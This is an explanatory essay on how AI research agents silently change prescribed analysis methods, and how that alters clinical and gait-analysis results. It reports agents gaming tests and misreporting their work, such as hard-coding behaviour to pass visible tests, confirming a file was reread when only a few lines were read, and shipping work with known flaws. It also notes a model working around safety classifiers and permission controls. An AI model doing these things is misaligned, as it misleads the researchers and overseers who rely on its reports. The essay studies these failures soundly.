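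A third case is harder to use because Yu and colleagues describe it differently in two places. In their summary, a text generator failed to compile and the agent replaced it with a string lookup. In their list of individual runs, the generator works but answers from memory when the document search fails. These may be two faults in one run, but this is unclear.

Missing data can prompt a similar repair. In the AutoResearch study, an agent running MiniMax M3 needed results for a meta-analysis of animal growth trials, but the figures were in images that its web tool could not read. It calculated group averages from assumed control weights and called this a "reconstruction", which gave careful readers some warning. It then reported pooled effects, including one with a p-value of 0.047, even though that value depended partly on numbers nobody had measured.

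Of the six causes, repairs are probably the easiest to trace if someone keeps the log, because an error message comes just before the change. The final script alone may show only a procedure that runs cleanly. Crashes probably don't explain most substitutions. The AutoResearch judge recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run, and classed only 7.9% of them as engineering problems. Looking only at runs with errors would therefore miss most of what went wrong, although the 7.9% figure doesn't measure how many method changes began with a crash.

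### Too little time or memory

Yu and colleagues give the example of a program that runs out of memory while processing images of 256 by 256 pixels. The agent can process fewer images at once, which takes longer but leaves the data unchanged. It can also shrink every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which lets the program finish but changes the data it analyses. Both changes would look like ordinary fixes in a log.

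In clinical work, an agent might run a permutation test, which estimates a p-value by reshuffling the treatment labels many times. If the true p-value is 0.04, the standard error of the estimate with n reshuffles is √(0.04 × 0.96 / n), or about 0.002 for 10,000 reshuffles and 0.02 for 100. An agent that cut the number to 100 to save time could easily get a p-value above 0.05, and the only sign of the change might be one number in the code.

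Yu and colleagues attribute silent protocol degradation largely to limits of this kind, but the six runs they list are more mixed. In one, the agent trained an image model on a small dataset without the large-scale pretraining that the original paper assumed, and accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Others involved an omitted training step, non-standard settings or the failed PEGASUS download. Some reductions may also have been approved, because a sample task specification in Yu and colleagues' paper allows smaller batches and fewer rounds of training so that the work fits on a laptop's graphics card.

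An agent can disclose such a reduction and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. In a robotics task from the AutoResearch study, an agent shrank camera images from 4,056 by 3,040 pixels to 64 by 64 and trained for 12 rounds instead of 139. Its system failed on all 50 test bins of objects, while the original method had succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. The agent listed the reductions as reasons for the gap but still declared the strong form of the hypothesis false.

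The clinical tests have not produced evidence of this cause, possibly because their datasets were small. The eye records, for example, should fit easily on an ordinary computer. Fei and colleagues also ran their agents under fixed limits on time and text, but did not report whether failures became more common as the agents neared those limits. So it remains unclear how much pressure it takes before an agent changes the method.

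### Working towards the check

An agent that can see how its work will be checked may satisfy the check and neglect the request. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this in software in *Building to the Test*. They tested two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In every run, they told the agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse, not as a single all-in-one demonstration.

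The researchers scored the work with 222 tests of the table's behaviour. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The tests had to run on a demonstration page because a table's behaviour is visible only when something displays it.

Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries and scored between 148 and 189. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11, the agent put some of the required behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. The twelfth agent never ran the tests, built a genuine library and scored 161.

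To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. A GPT-5.5 run and a Claude run whose library worked both had perfect scores beforehand. After the library's column-resizing code was disabled, all 29 resizing tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, but 12 of the 29 failed in the Claude run.

A warning may have helped a little. Six of the 12 runs were instructed to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and two of those six showed the fault. Five of the six runs without that warning also showed it. The researchers changed several other parts of the instructions at the same time, so the warning may not explain the difference.

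Training could encourage agents to replace a required method. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a test only approximates what a person wants, and that training a model to pass tests widens the gap between the two. In the team's coding data, a model retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the model overall. Training that rewards only passing will tend to reinforce shortcuts like these.

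Research agents have also skipped the required method to get a good score. In one AutoResearch task, an agent had to learn the solution to an equation from supplied data, but the task's documentation stated the exact solution. The agent submitted that formula without opening the training data or running the required method, and its error was close to zero.

None of the clinical tests shows this cause clearly. The agent in the SEER study had the published results, so it could have adjusted an analysis until the numbers matched, but the researchers do not report that it did. The risk seems greatest when a plan or prompt includes an expected result. An agent told to expect 5,978 eyes could change the inclusion rule until it got 5,978. This would leave a series of attempts in the log, ending when the number matched.

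### Instructions that fade over a long session

An agent may read the plan at the start and still be writing code hundreds of steps later. By then, error messages, file listings and new requests have filled much of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Some agent software replaces older material with a summary, and a rule left out of the summary may no longer affect the code.

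An agent can drop earlier instructions when it receives a new request, even without a summary. In its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, and that the new model handles such messages better. In a trial, a statistician might ask for an extra figure, and the agent might then fail to apply an exclusion from the plan.

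A programmer's account, *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, describes how a reminder lost its effect. The programmer had set up Claude to reread a file of coding rules periodically and confirm that it had done so. Claude read the whole file at first. After the reminder happened to appear twice in a row, Claude read only the first 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines on successive occasions, but still confirmed each time that it had reread the file. This is one user's experience in software, and Claude could equally have been trying to satisfy the check, since it supplied both the reading and the confirmation that the reminder asked for.

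Neither source measured how compliance changes with session length, and neither did the clinical tests. One agent in the eye test planned to exclude the injection count but later included it in the code. Fading might explain that, but so might the familiar coding pattern. If fading were the cause, the rule should appear in the log's early steps but not in later summaries, and violations should become more common as the session goes on.

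### Did the agent miss the rule or break it knowingly?

Some agents never saw the rule, while others stated it and then did something else. A log can often show which happened. If the agent never opened the file containing the rule, or read only its first few lines, it missed the rule. If it restated the rule and then wrote code that broke it, as in the eye run just mentioned, it had at least read the rule. In many runs, the agent read the plan but never mentioned the requirement, so there is no way to tell whether it overlooked the requirement or disregarded it.

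The distinction affects what might help. Do and colleagues added rules to their agents' prompts, including one to inspect the relevant files. In one framework, file-reading failures fell from 52% to 39%, which suggests that reminders help an agent find what it would otherwise miss. But failures to complete the task rose from 32% to 44%, though this may partly be measurement error, because the AI judge of task completion agreed with human reviewers only 72% of the time. The average across all 11 kinds of misbehaviour barely changed. Combining the rules with specialised tools for each task cut the average misbehaviour rate in that framework by about half.

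Explicit prohibitions also only partly prevent shortcuts. A summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes a test on coding problems that had no honest solution and were designed to elicit shortcuts. The model took a shortcut on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to (*Section 4a*).

Agents also acknowledge faults in their own work without fixing them. In 82.5% of the 800 AutoResearch runs, the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw during its final review and delivered the work anyway. In one run, the agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. It wrote in its review that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable", then opened the abstract with that finding. Recognising a flaw is different from acknowledging a rule, but in both cases the agent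 has the information it needs and leaves its work unchanged.

What an agent writes before acting is useful evidence of how it came to change the method. In the software-library study, one agent stated that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and an audit found that the code it then wrote did just that. It is reasonable to connect the statement to the code, but this doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the result, since the model might have written the same code without it.

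An explanation given afterwards is weaker evidence. When the programmer asked Claude about the shortened readings, it said it had "optimized against the check". That is plausible, but Claude gave this explanation in response to an accusation, and it may be only a likely-sounding account of its own log. Reasoning that never mentions the plan's exclusion is even weaker evidence, because the agent may have missed the exclusion or set it aside without writing that down.

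Newer models may make this evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it, and warns that not observing failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. An online review of the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but this comparison does not give a rate that a trial statistician could use. Anthropic also found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, or started helper agents with permission checks turned off.

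That is a low rate, but an analysis can involve many completions. The biology agents mentioned earlier averaged 695 model turns per attempt. If each turn counted as one completion and had an independent 0.01% chance of a problem, about 7% of attempts would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic's figure is an upper limit and problems may cluster in a few sessions. The figure also concerns permissions, not statistical methods. For those, a hospital would need a rate per finished analysis.

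## How a changed method alters a clinical result

Replacing the required method can halve an effect, reverse it or leave it exactly the same, and the size of the code change is a poor guide to which will happen. Swapping one inequality sign can alter the result more than rewriting the analysis in another programming language. The effect on the result depends on whether the new code compares different patients from those the plan intended, or gives them different values.

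### What the Cox model compares

The Cox model describes the rate at which patients have an event, such as dying or reaching 70 letters on an eye chart:

λ(t|x) = λ0(t) exp(βx)

Here λ(t|x) is the rate at time t for a patient whose variable has the value x, λ0(t) is the rate for a patient with x = 0, and β is the coefficient the analyst estimates. Raising x by one unit multiplies the rate by exp(β), the hazard ratio. With several variables, βx becomes the sum β1x1 + β2x2 + …, and each coefficient describes the effect of changing its own variable while the others stay fixed.

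Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, compare fitting a Cox model to a lottery. Each event is a draw, and every patient still under observation holds tickets in proportion to exp(βx). The program estimates the β that best predicts who is drawn. All patients in a draw have the same baseline hazard, λ0(t), at that moment, so it cancels out. The estimate therefore depends on who is in each draw and each patient's value of x just before it.

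### Adding the injection count

The plan for the eye records left the number of injections out of the formula, so the coefficient for starting vision measures the difference in outcome between eyes that started five letters apart, whatever treatment followed. Adding the count limits the comparison to eyes that have had the same number of injections. Doctors decide on injections partly by how the eye is doing, so the count can reflect some of the advantage of a good start, and that part then shifts from the coefficient for starting vision to the one for injections.

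In ordinary linear regression, omitting the injection count shifts the coefficient for starting vision by the effect of one more injection multiplied by the difference in injections associated with a five-letter difference in starting vision. This rule holds only approximately for the Cox model. The reference hazard ratio in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* was 1.434, which gives a coefficient (β) of 0.360. The first guided Chat run gave a hazard ratio of 1.260 and a β of 0.231. If the injection count caused the whole gap, this product is about 0.13, more than a third of the reference coefficient.

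The program calculated both coefficients correctly, but they measure different things. The second is hard to interpret because an eye that was in poor condition at the start and still had few injections may be unusual in ways that nobody recorded.

The same problem is more serious in a randomised trial. The FDA's guidance on covariates (the patient characteristics in a model) repeats ICH's caution against adjusting for any measured after randomisation, since the treatment could have affected them. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, a model that holds later blood pressure fixed will remove much of the drug's benefit from the estimate.

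### Values from the future

The result also depends on whether the agent codes the injection count as the number given so far, which changes over time, or as the total at the end of follow-up. Using the total breaks a basic rule of the Cox model that a patient's value at any moment may depend on the past but not on the future. An eye that reaches 70 letters within weeks has had little time to collect injections, so a low total will seem to predict quick success when it is actually a result of it.

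Therneau and colleagues show how large this kind of false effect can be. In real survival data from patients with advanced lung cancer, they randomly assigned "responses" to treatment, giving each patient a 5% chance at each monthly visit for up to 12 visits. A patient who lived long enough for only one visit had a 5% chance of ever responding, while one who lived for 12 visits had a 46% chance, so the responders were mostly patients who had survived longer. A Cox model that treated response as known from the start gave a hazard ratio of 1.9 (p < 0.001).

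Doctors have acted on a result of this kind. A 1981 analysis grouped breast cancer patients by how much of their planned chemotherapy they received, and those who received more appeared to live much longer. Patients who died early could not finish their treatment, so early death had caused the low doses. According to Therneau and colleagues, the finding "actively harmed patients" and could encourage doctors to delay dose reductions that patients needed because of side effects.

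An obvious fix reversed the bias. It measured each patient's dose as a share of the dose planned up to that patient's last visit. Doctors cut doses more often in later cycles, so patients who lived longer had lower shares, and a smaller dose seemed protective. Adjusting for the dose received so far, updated during treatment, avoids both errors. All three versions would probably be reported as "adjusted for dose".

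### Per letter or per five letters

A hazard ratio can only be interpreted with its unit. The ratio of 1.075 per letter from several eye runs matches the reference figure of 1.434 per five letters, because hazard ratios multiply and 1.075^5 is about 1.436. Multiplying the 7.5% increase by five would incorrectly give 37.5%. Rounding explains the remaining difference, since values that round to 1.075 per letter give between 1.432 and 1.439 over five letters.

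Changing the unit does not affect the p-value, the concordance or any prediction, but someone may later misread 1.075 as a weak effect or put it in a table beside 1.434 from another study. If the plan specifies five-letter steps, the agent has still departed from it. A reader who knows the unit can convert the result back with a calculator, which is not possible for the injection count.

### Extra rows and a better-looking score

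Splitting a patient's follow-up into intervals, with one row of data for each, does not by itself distort the results of a Cox model. At each event, the program uses only the row that covers that moment, so it counts each patient once. Therneau and colleagues expanded a liver-disease dataset from 418 rows to 42,401 so that age could change over time. A coarser split, into 2,393 rows, gave almost the same result. But if a patient's intervals overlap, the program counts that patient twice at any event during the overlap, which can change the coefficients.

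Concordance counts a pair of patients as correct when the one with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. *Concordance for Survival Time Data* (Kremers, 2007) defines it for variables that change over time. At each event, this definition compares the patient who had it once with every other patient still at risk, using their values at that time. Software that treats each row as a separate patient counts patients with several rows more than once.

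Splitting each patient's follow-up into yearly rows can raise a model's concordance without changing its predictions, if the program treats each row as a separate patient. In a three-patient example, Ann has an event after six months, Ben has one after 18 months, and Cal has none in ten years. The model gives Ben the highest risk, Ann the next and Cal the lowest. It ranks every pair correctly except Ann and Ben, so the concordance is 2/3, or 0.67. After the split, Ann has one row, Ben two and Cal ten. Ann's event is now ranked incorrectly against Ben's two rows and correctly against Cal's ten, and Ben's event is ranked correctly against the nine of Cal's rows that end later. The concordance rises to 19/21, or 0.90, because long survivors have the most rows and are usually the easiest patients to tell apart from those with early events.

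Something like this may explain the eye run in which concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. That run had about 14 rows per eye, compared with six in the reference analysis. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra intervals but don't show the calculation, so the exact mechanism is uncertain. A correct calculation can also give a higher figure after splitting if the new rows contain more information about who is about to die. Kremers followed 861 patients with liver disease, and concordance rose from 79.2% to 82.0% when he replaced their first laboratory scores with updated ones, using 3,861 records.

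### Patients who leave early

Suppose a trial measures memory at five visits and the drug has no effect. Everyone in both arms would lose 2 points before each visit, for a total of 10 by the end. After the first visit, 40% of the treated patients leave, perhaps because of side effects, along with 10% of the control patients. The plan requires multiple imputation, but the agent instead fills in each patient's missing scores with their last recorded value, a method called last observation carried forward (LOCF).

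Every patient who left now counts as having lost only 2 points, while those who stayed lost 10. With 40% of the treated arm and 10% of the control arm leaving, the mean loss is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points in the treated arm and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 points in the control arm. A drug with no effect therefore appears to save 2.4 points. The analysis misses 8 points of decline for each patient who left, so the error in the drug's estimated effect is 8 points times the difference between the two dropout rates. The error is zero if the rates are equal, and if more control patients leave, the drug appears to do harm.

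Dropping everyone with missing data would give the right answer here because the patients who left were declining as fast as those who stayed. Often the two groups decline at different speeds. Suppose instead that half the patients in each arm lose 3 points per visit, the other half lose 1, and only the fast decliners leave. The average loss would still have been 10 points in both arms if everyone had stayed. The table shows the false benefit, in points, under each method.

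| Who leaves after the first visit | Last value carried forward | Complete cases only | Multiple imputation using first-visit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the typical decline | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only fast decliners | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are averages over many trials, and they depend on a correct imputation model. The first visit shows who is declining fast, so the model can fill in a large loss for those patients. *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* states more generally that multiple imputation is unbiased when dropout is random or when the variables in the analysis and imputation models explain it. If patients leave because of a sudden decline that no visit recorded, multiple imputation can also give misleading results.

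Some analysts have defended LOCF as cautious, and it can be when a treatment is meant to improve patients' condition, because it assumes that those who leave would have improved no further. *Missing Data Approaches in eHealth Research* notes that when a treatment is meant to slow a decline, as in Alzheimer's disease, LOCF can make the treatment look better than it is. *The impact of analytic method on interpretation of outcomes* adds that the bias depends on what happens in both arms, so its direction is hard to predict. An agent that switches to LOCF "to be conservative" therefore can't know whether the result is conservative.

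### A different population answers a different question

An estimand is the exact effect that a trial sets out to measure. It specifies the patients, the treatments, the outcome, how to handle events such as stopping the drug, and which number will summarise the difference between treatments. An agent can run a model correctly and still estimate a different effect from the one the trial specified.

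Suppose 100 patients are assigned to a drug. Sixty keep taking it and gain 5 points each, while 40 stop and gain nothing. The control patients also gain nothing. The average benefit across everyone assigned to the drug is 3 points, but it becomes 5 if the agent drops the 40 who stopped. The 3-point figure estimates the effect of prescribing the drug to similar patients. The 5-point figure is meant to describe people who keep taking it, but it is a fair estimate only if those 60 would have gained nothing without the drug. Randomisation can't guarantee this because it didn't determine who kept taking the drug.

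Most trial plans call for analysing every randomised participant in their assigned group, an approach called intention-to-treat. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, notes that an analysis that excludes any randomised participant is not strictly intention-to-treat. Software that drops incomplete rows without warning can therefore change the estimand (the treatment effect being estimated) without anyone mentioning a change in who was analysed.

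Liu and colleagues found that changing how patients were selected from a cancer registry changed a clinical result. A published study of bone sarcoma had found no significant improvement in mortality in the 2000s or 2010s compared with the 1990s. The team's AI agent selected patients by the codes for where the tumour began instead of the registry's own "Bones and Joints" category. This added 3,974 records, and both later decades now showed significant improvements. A medical expert on the team judged the new definition less defensible because it changed which disease the study was about.

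The choice of summary measure also changes the reported number. If a drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 20% to 10%, the risk difference is 10 percentage points, the risk ratio is 0.50 and the odds ratio is 0.44, and all three are correct. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, fixed the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) before comparing AI analysts, because two analysts can seem to disagree when they have only estimated different quantities.

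### Choosing among several tests

If a drug does nothing, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^5). A plan can reduce that chance to 4.9% by requiring each test to reach the 1% level.

An agent that tries five analyses and reports the best one has not corrected for multiple testing, but its p-value still looks as if it came from a single test. At a 5% significance threshold, the actual risk of a false positive is usually between 5% and 23%, depending on how much the analyses overlap. A reader can't judge that risk without knowing what else the agent ran.

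*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured the effect of searching through many models. Each agent fitted 100 models to a dataset, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. For a question about immigration and support for the welfare state, some agents were described in their prompts as favourable to immigration and others as opposed to it. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result.

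The two groups of agents reported opposing effects, with a gap 72% as large as the one between human research teams with the same views. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, the gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear. The two groups had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents saw more results and decided what to try next, and it widened again when they chose what to report. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

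These agents were free to choose their methods, so none of them broke a plan. But an agent that abandons a required method gains the same freedom, often after it has seen some results. A prompt that mentions the sponsor's hopes for a drug might then affect it as the personas affected these agents, although nobody has tested this on a trial.

Evidence is mixed on how much an agent's expectations alone affect its results. Bertran and colleagues ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, one of them from a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Telling some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible made only a modest difference. Telling agents to search for support had a large effect. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under a prompt that encouraged fishing for results than under the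 most sceptical prompt. These findings may differ from those of the immigration study because each agent there had to fit 100 models, which gave a mild preference many opportunities to affect the results.

Agents' results also vary when they have no assigned opinion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI analysts given the same question disagreed about as much as human teams do. Reading the five top-rated reports reduced their disagreement but did not eliminate it.

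### How often a different choice changes the conclusion

Medical findings may be more robust than those in social science. After reproducing the published cancer studies, Liu and colleagues took the 579 findings that their agent had matched in full and looked for reasonable alternatives to the original choices, such as another cohort definition, endpoint or statistical model. Where possible, they changed one choice at a time. They used six combinations of AI model and software for this work. One of the AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored how seriously each change affected the original paper's conclusions, so some of the work it scored was its own.

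At least one of the six flagged a major effect for 55 findings (9.5%), but two or more agreed on only 14. The team's medical expert then examined ten of the flagged cases in depth. In nine, no defensible alternative had changed the conclusion in a way that mattered. The tenth, which needed more statistical work, was a claim that rising rates of a rare melanoma came mainly from tumours in the nasal cavity. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the nasal and non-nasal trends. If those ten cases were typical, a sound alternative would probably overturn closer to 1% of findings than 10%.

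This is good news for published cancer research, but it is weaker evidence that substitutions by agents are harmless. The researchers were looking for alternatives that an expert could defend, while an agent that misreads a plan or patches a crash can make a substitution that no expert would defend. The bone sarcoma case was counted as one of the nine harmless cases because the expert rejected the new cohort. In a trial where nobody noticed the new cohort, the reversed conclusion would have stood. Many of the 20 papers also report rates and trends from a very large registry, and those figures may be less sensitive to the choice of model than a treatment effect in a trial of 300 patients.

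Agents do much worse when they must choose the test themselves. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task supplies a question and a dataset but no method, and the agent must choose a test, run it, and report a p-value and a conclusion. These are compared with a reference analysis that experts have checked. On the 222 hard tasks, which involve methods such as Cox regression or flaws planted in the data, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion 58.3% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible conclusions. It reached the right conclusion with a p-value similar to the reference only 30.5% of the time. On the 203 easier tasks, the figures were 92.9% and 64.7%.

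The researchers used a generous standard for calling two results "similar". They converted each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors from zero that would produce it, and accepted a difference of up to 0.5. If the reference p-value was 0.05, anything from about 0.014 to 0.14 counted as similar, provided the conclusion also matched.

One task was to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the tumour's purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme samples dominated the data. GPT-5.4 identified them but still ran a linear regression and reported a highly significant relationship. A rank-based test, in which an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest, found no significant relationship. If a plan had required the rank test, switching to linear regression would have turned a negative result into a positive one without any error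 in the code.

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may choose better methods. P-Bench also scores a defensible method as wrong if its p-value differs from the reference. Even so, the results are a reason for caution when an agent replaces a mandated test on the grounds that another fits the data better.

### When a different model labels the data

Some trials and safety studies depend on labels taken from text, such as whether a doctor's notes mention a rash. If the analysis plan names one language model for the labeling and the agent uses another, the labels can change even if the statistical code stays the same.

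In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated an antibiotic safety study with 10,000 patients. The drug's true effect on the adverse event was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, or an odds ratio of about 2.7. They compared three hypothetical labellers.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses more events in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
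| Misses more events in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

In the simulation, the least accurate labeller produced the odds ratio closest to the true value. The second labeller missed 25% of the events in treated patients but only 1% in the other patients, which made the drug look much safer than it was. An agent that replaced the second labeller with the third would have raised accuracy slightly and nearly tripled the odds ratio. The researchers chose these error rates to show the mechanism, so a sponsor can't use the simulation to estimate how often real models behave like this.

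They also tested eight real models on essays from a randomised trial of a reading programme for 5,494 young schoolchildren. The programme's effect was 0.44 when humans graded the essays and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when the models did. A model's agreement with the human graders did not reliably indicate how close its estimate would be to theirs. The model whose scores matched theirs most closely, with a correlation of 0.73, gave a fairly modest effect, while the largest came from a model with a correlation of 0.65. In a second study, of Russian television news, using two of the eight models reversed the direction of the main finding.

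### Substitutions that leave the result alone

Some changes make no difference, and for a few of them it is possible to prove it. Suppose a plan calls for each patient's age at the start of a trial, and the agent uses current age instead. At an event at time t, everyone in the draw has aged by the same amount, so the extra term cancels:

exp(β(a_i + t)) / Σ exp(β(a_j + t)) = exp(βa_i) / Σ exp(βa_j)

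Here a_i is the starting age of the patient who had the event, and the sum covers everyone at risk. The two analyses give the same coefficient. If the formula contains age squared, the terms no longer cancel and the results can differ.

The Cox model also depends more on the order of events than on their exact dates. Therneau and colleagues use the example of a heart transplant study in which one patient died on the day of entry, leaving a follow-up time of zero, which the program can't accept. They moved the death to half a day later. A standard textbook instead adds a day to everyone's follow-up, and the result is the same. The different defaults for tied events in R and Python don't matter if no two patients have an event at the same time, and the choice of missing-data rule doesn't matter if no data are missing.

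In these examples, whether the change is harmless depends on the data as well as the code. Therneau and colleagues made up a dataset of seven patients and estimated the effect of diabetes on survival with two versions of the code. One version counted a patient as diabetic only after the date of diagnosis, and the other from that date onwards. The first gave a hazard ratio of 1.28 and the second 1.07, because one patient was diagnosed on the day another died. If the diagnosis had come a day earlier or later, the two versions would have given the same hazard ratio.

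## How a changed method alters a biomechanical measurement

In the survival examples, the agent started from values that someone had already recorded, such as an age or a date of diagnosis. For a knee angle, software must first calculate the value from the positions of markers or of points in a video. An agent that changes this calculation changes the measurement before any statistical analysis begins.

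In a typical clinical gait analysis, software smooths the recorded positions, estimates where the joint centres lie, calculates joint angles, and detects when each foot touches and leaves the ground. It then combines the movement data with the forces measured under the feet. A laboratory's procedure specifies a method for each step, and most of the alternatives are accepted methods that other laboratories use.

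### Recording positions and filling gaps

In a marker-based laboratory, cameras record small reflective balls on the patient's skin, often 100 to 300 times a second, and software calculates their 3D positions. Markerless systems estimate the positions of body points from ordinary video.

Cameras sometimes lose sight of a marker, and the software has to fill the gap. Caron-Laramée, Walha and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Three Motion Capture-Based Algorithms for Spatiotemporal Gait Characteristics*, filled gaps with a curve that follows the shape of the surrounding data. An agent might instead join the two ends with a straight line, which is easier to code. The two methods usually agree closely when the gap is only a few frames long. But if the toe marker disappears while passing through its lowest point, the straight line misses that point, and a later step that searches for it will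 pick the wrong time.

### How much to smooth

Recorded positions contain noise, partly because skin slides over bone and cameras have limited resolution. Much of this noise changes faster than the body moves in walking, so laboratories use a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and shrinks fast ones. The cut-off frequency is roughly where the shrinking starts. *Filtering Biomechanical Signals in Movement Analysis* (Crenna, Rossi and Berardengo, 2021) gives 3 to 10 Hz (cycles per second) as the common range for cut-offs, with about 6 Hz being typical.

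The cut-off matters most for acceleration. Suppose noise moves a marker 1 mm to either side of its true position 20 times a second. Software gets acceleration by differentiating position twice, which multiplies the size of a wobble at frequency f by (2πf)²:

0.001 × (2π × 20)² ≈ 15.8 m/s²

That is about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, from an error that would hardly show on a plot of positions.

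Many laboratories use a second-order Butterworth filter and run it through the recording twice, forwards and then backwards. Elmer and Martin (2009), in *Fourier Series Approximations and Low Pass Filtering*, explain that one pass makes the smoothed data lag behind the original and that the backward pass removes the lag. The two passes together multiply a wobble at frequency f by

1 / (1 + (f/fc)⁴)

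where fc is the cut-off. (A digital filter follows this formula closely when the cameras record a few hundred frames a second.) With a cut-off of 6 Hz, the filter leaves 0.8% of the 20 Hz wobble, or 0.13 m/s² of false acceleration. With 15 Hz it leaves 24%, or 3.8 m/s².

By convention, a filter should keep about 71% of the amplitude of an oscillation at its cut-off frequency, but a second pass reduces this to 50%. The usual correction is to divide the cut-off by 0.802, which raises it. In *Player Monitoring in Indoor Team Sports*, for example, researchers ran the filter at 6.23 Hz to get a 5 Hz cut-off. The programming site CodeProject warns that many people apply the factor at the wrong point in the calculation, though the error is small at low frequencies. At the team-sports study's 100 frames a second, the stricter calculation would have given 6.20 Hz.

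The table shows what each version does to the false acceleration and to a real movement at 6 Hz.

| Cut-off in the procedure | Corrected for two passes? | False acceleration left (m/s²) | Real 6 Hz movement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Hz | No | 0.13 | 50% |
| 6 Hz | Yes | 0.30 | 71% |
| 15 Hz | No | 3.8 | 98% |
| 15 Hz | Yes | 6.8 | 99% |

A procedure that specifies only "6 Hz Butterworth, two passes" allows two different filters, and one leaves more than twice as much false acceleration as the other.

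The last column shows the opposite danger, that a low cut-off removes real movement along with the noise. Van den Bogert and de Koning warn that this is a particular problem in movements with impacts, such as running. *Changes in walking and running in patients with hip dysplasia* accordingly used a marker cut-off of 6 Hz for walking and 12 Hz for running. An agent that applied the walking cut-off to the running trials would produce smoother curves and lose some of the impact.

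The effect of a changed filter cut-off on the final result depends on which measurement the laboratory reports. Sinclair, Taylor and Hobbs (2013), in *Digital Filtering of Three-Dimensional Lower Extremity Kinematics*, filtered movement data from 20 runners at eight cut-offs from 1 to 25 Hz. Peak joint angles did not differ significantly between cut-offs of 5 Hz and above, but peak angular acceleration differed between every pair of cut-offs in almost every comparison. An unauthorised change from 6 to 10 Hz might therefore be harmless in a study of knee angles but serious in a study of joint acceleration.

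The "optimal" cut-off an agent finds can depend on the rule it uses. Sinclair and colleagues got 10 Hz from two standard rules, one based on what the filter removes and one that keeps 95% of the signal's power. Keeping 99% of the power gave 25 Hz, which left visible noise.

The number and order of processing steps also affect the result. Elmer and Martin filter positions once and then differentiate, whereas Crenna and colleagues filter the positions and then filter again after each of two differentiations. With a 10 Hz cut-off, one round of two-pass filtering reduces a real 5 Hz acceleration by about 6%, and three rounds reduce it by about 17%, yet both procedures would be reported as a 10 Hz Butterworth filter. Filters also distort the ends of a recording, in Crenna and colleagues' test for about the first 0.2 seconds. If an agent cuts out a single stride before filtering instead of afterwards,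 that distortion falls at heel strike.

### Finding the joint centres

Nobody can put a marker on the centre of the hip joint, so software estimates its position from markers on the pelvis, using equations fitted to other people's anatomy. In *Predicting the location of the hip joint centres*, Hara, McGinley and colleagues (2016) used CT scans of 157 deceased people, including 37 children. They criticised the equations then in use for relying on fairly small datasets and ignoring age and sex.

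The estimated position of the hip centre affects the calculated hip moment. A moment is the turning effect of a force about a joint, equal to the force multiplied by the distance between the joint centre and the force's line of action. When a 70 kg person stands on one leg, the ground pushes up with about 690 N. Moving the estimated hip centre 30 mm further from the force's line of action adds 690 × 0.03 ≈ 21 Nm to the calculated moment, or about 0.3 Nm per kilogram of body mass, even though the person's stance has not changed.

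Camomilla, Cereatti and colleagues (2017), in *Methodological factors affecting joint moments estimation in clinical gait analysis*, review a simulation in which placing the hip centre 30 mm too far forward and outward shifted the flexion–extension moment by about 22% of its range and the sideways moment by about 15%. It also delayed the flexion–extension moment by about a quarter of a stride. The direction of the error also matters. One team in the review, whose hip centres were too far forward and too high, overestimated the peak flexion moment. Another, whose hip centres were mostly too low, underestimated the peak extension moment by up to 23%.

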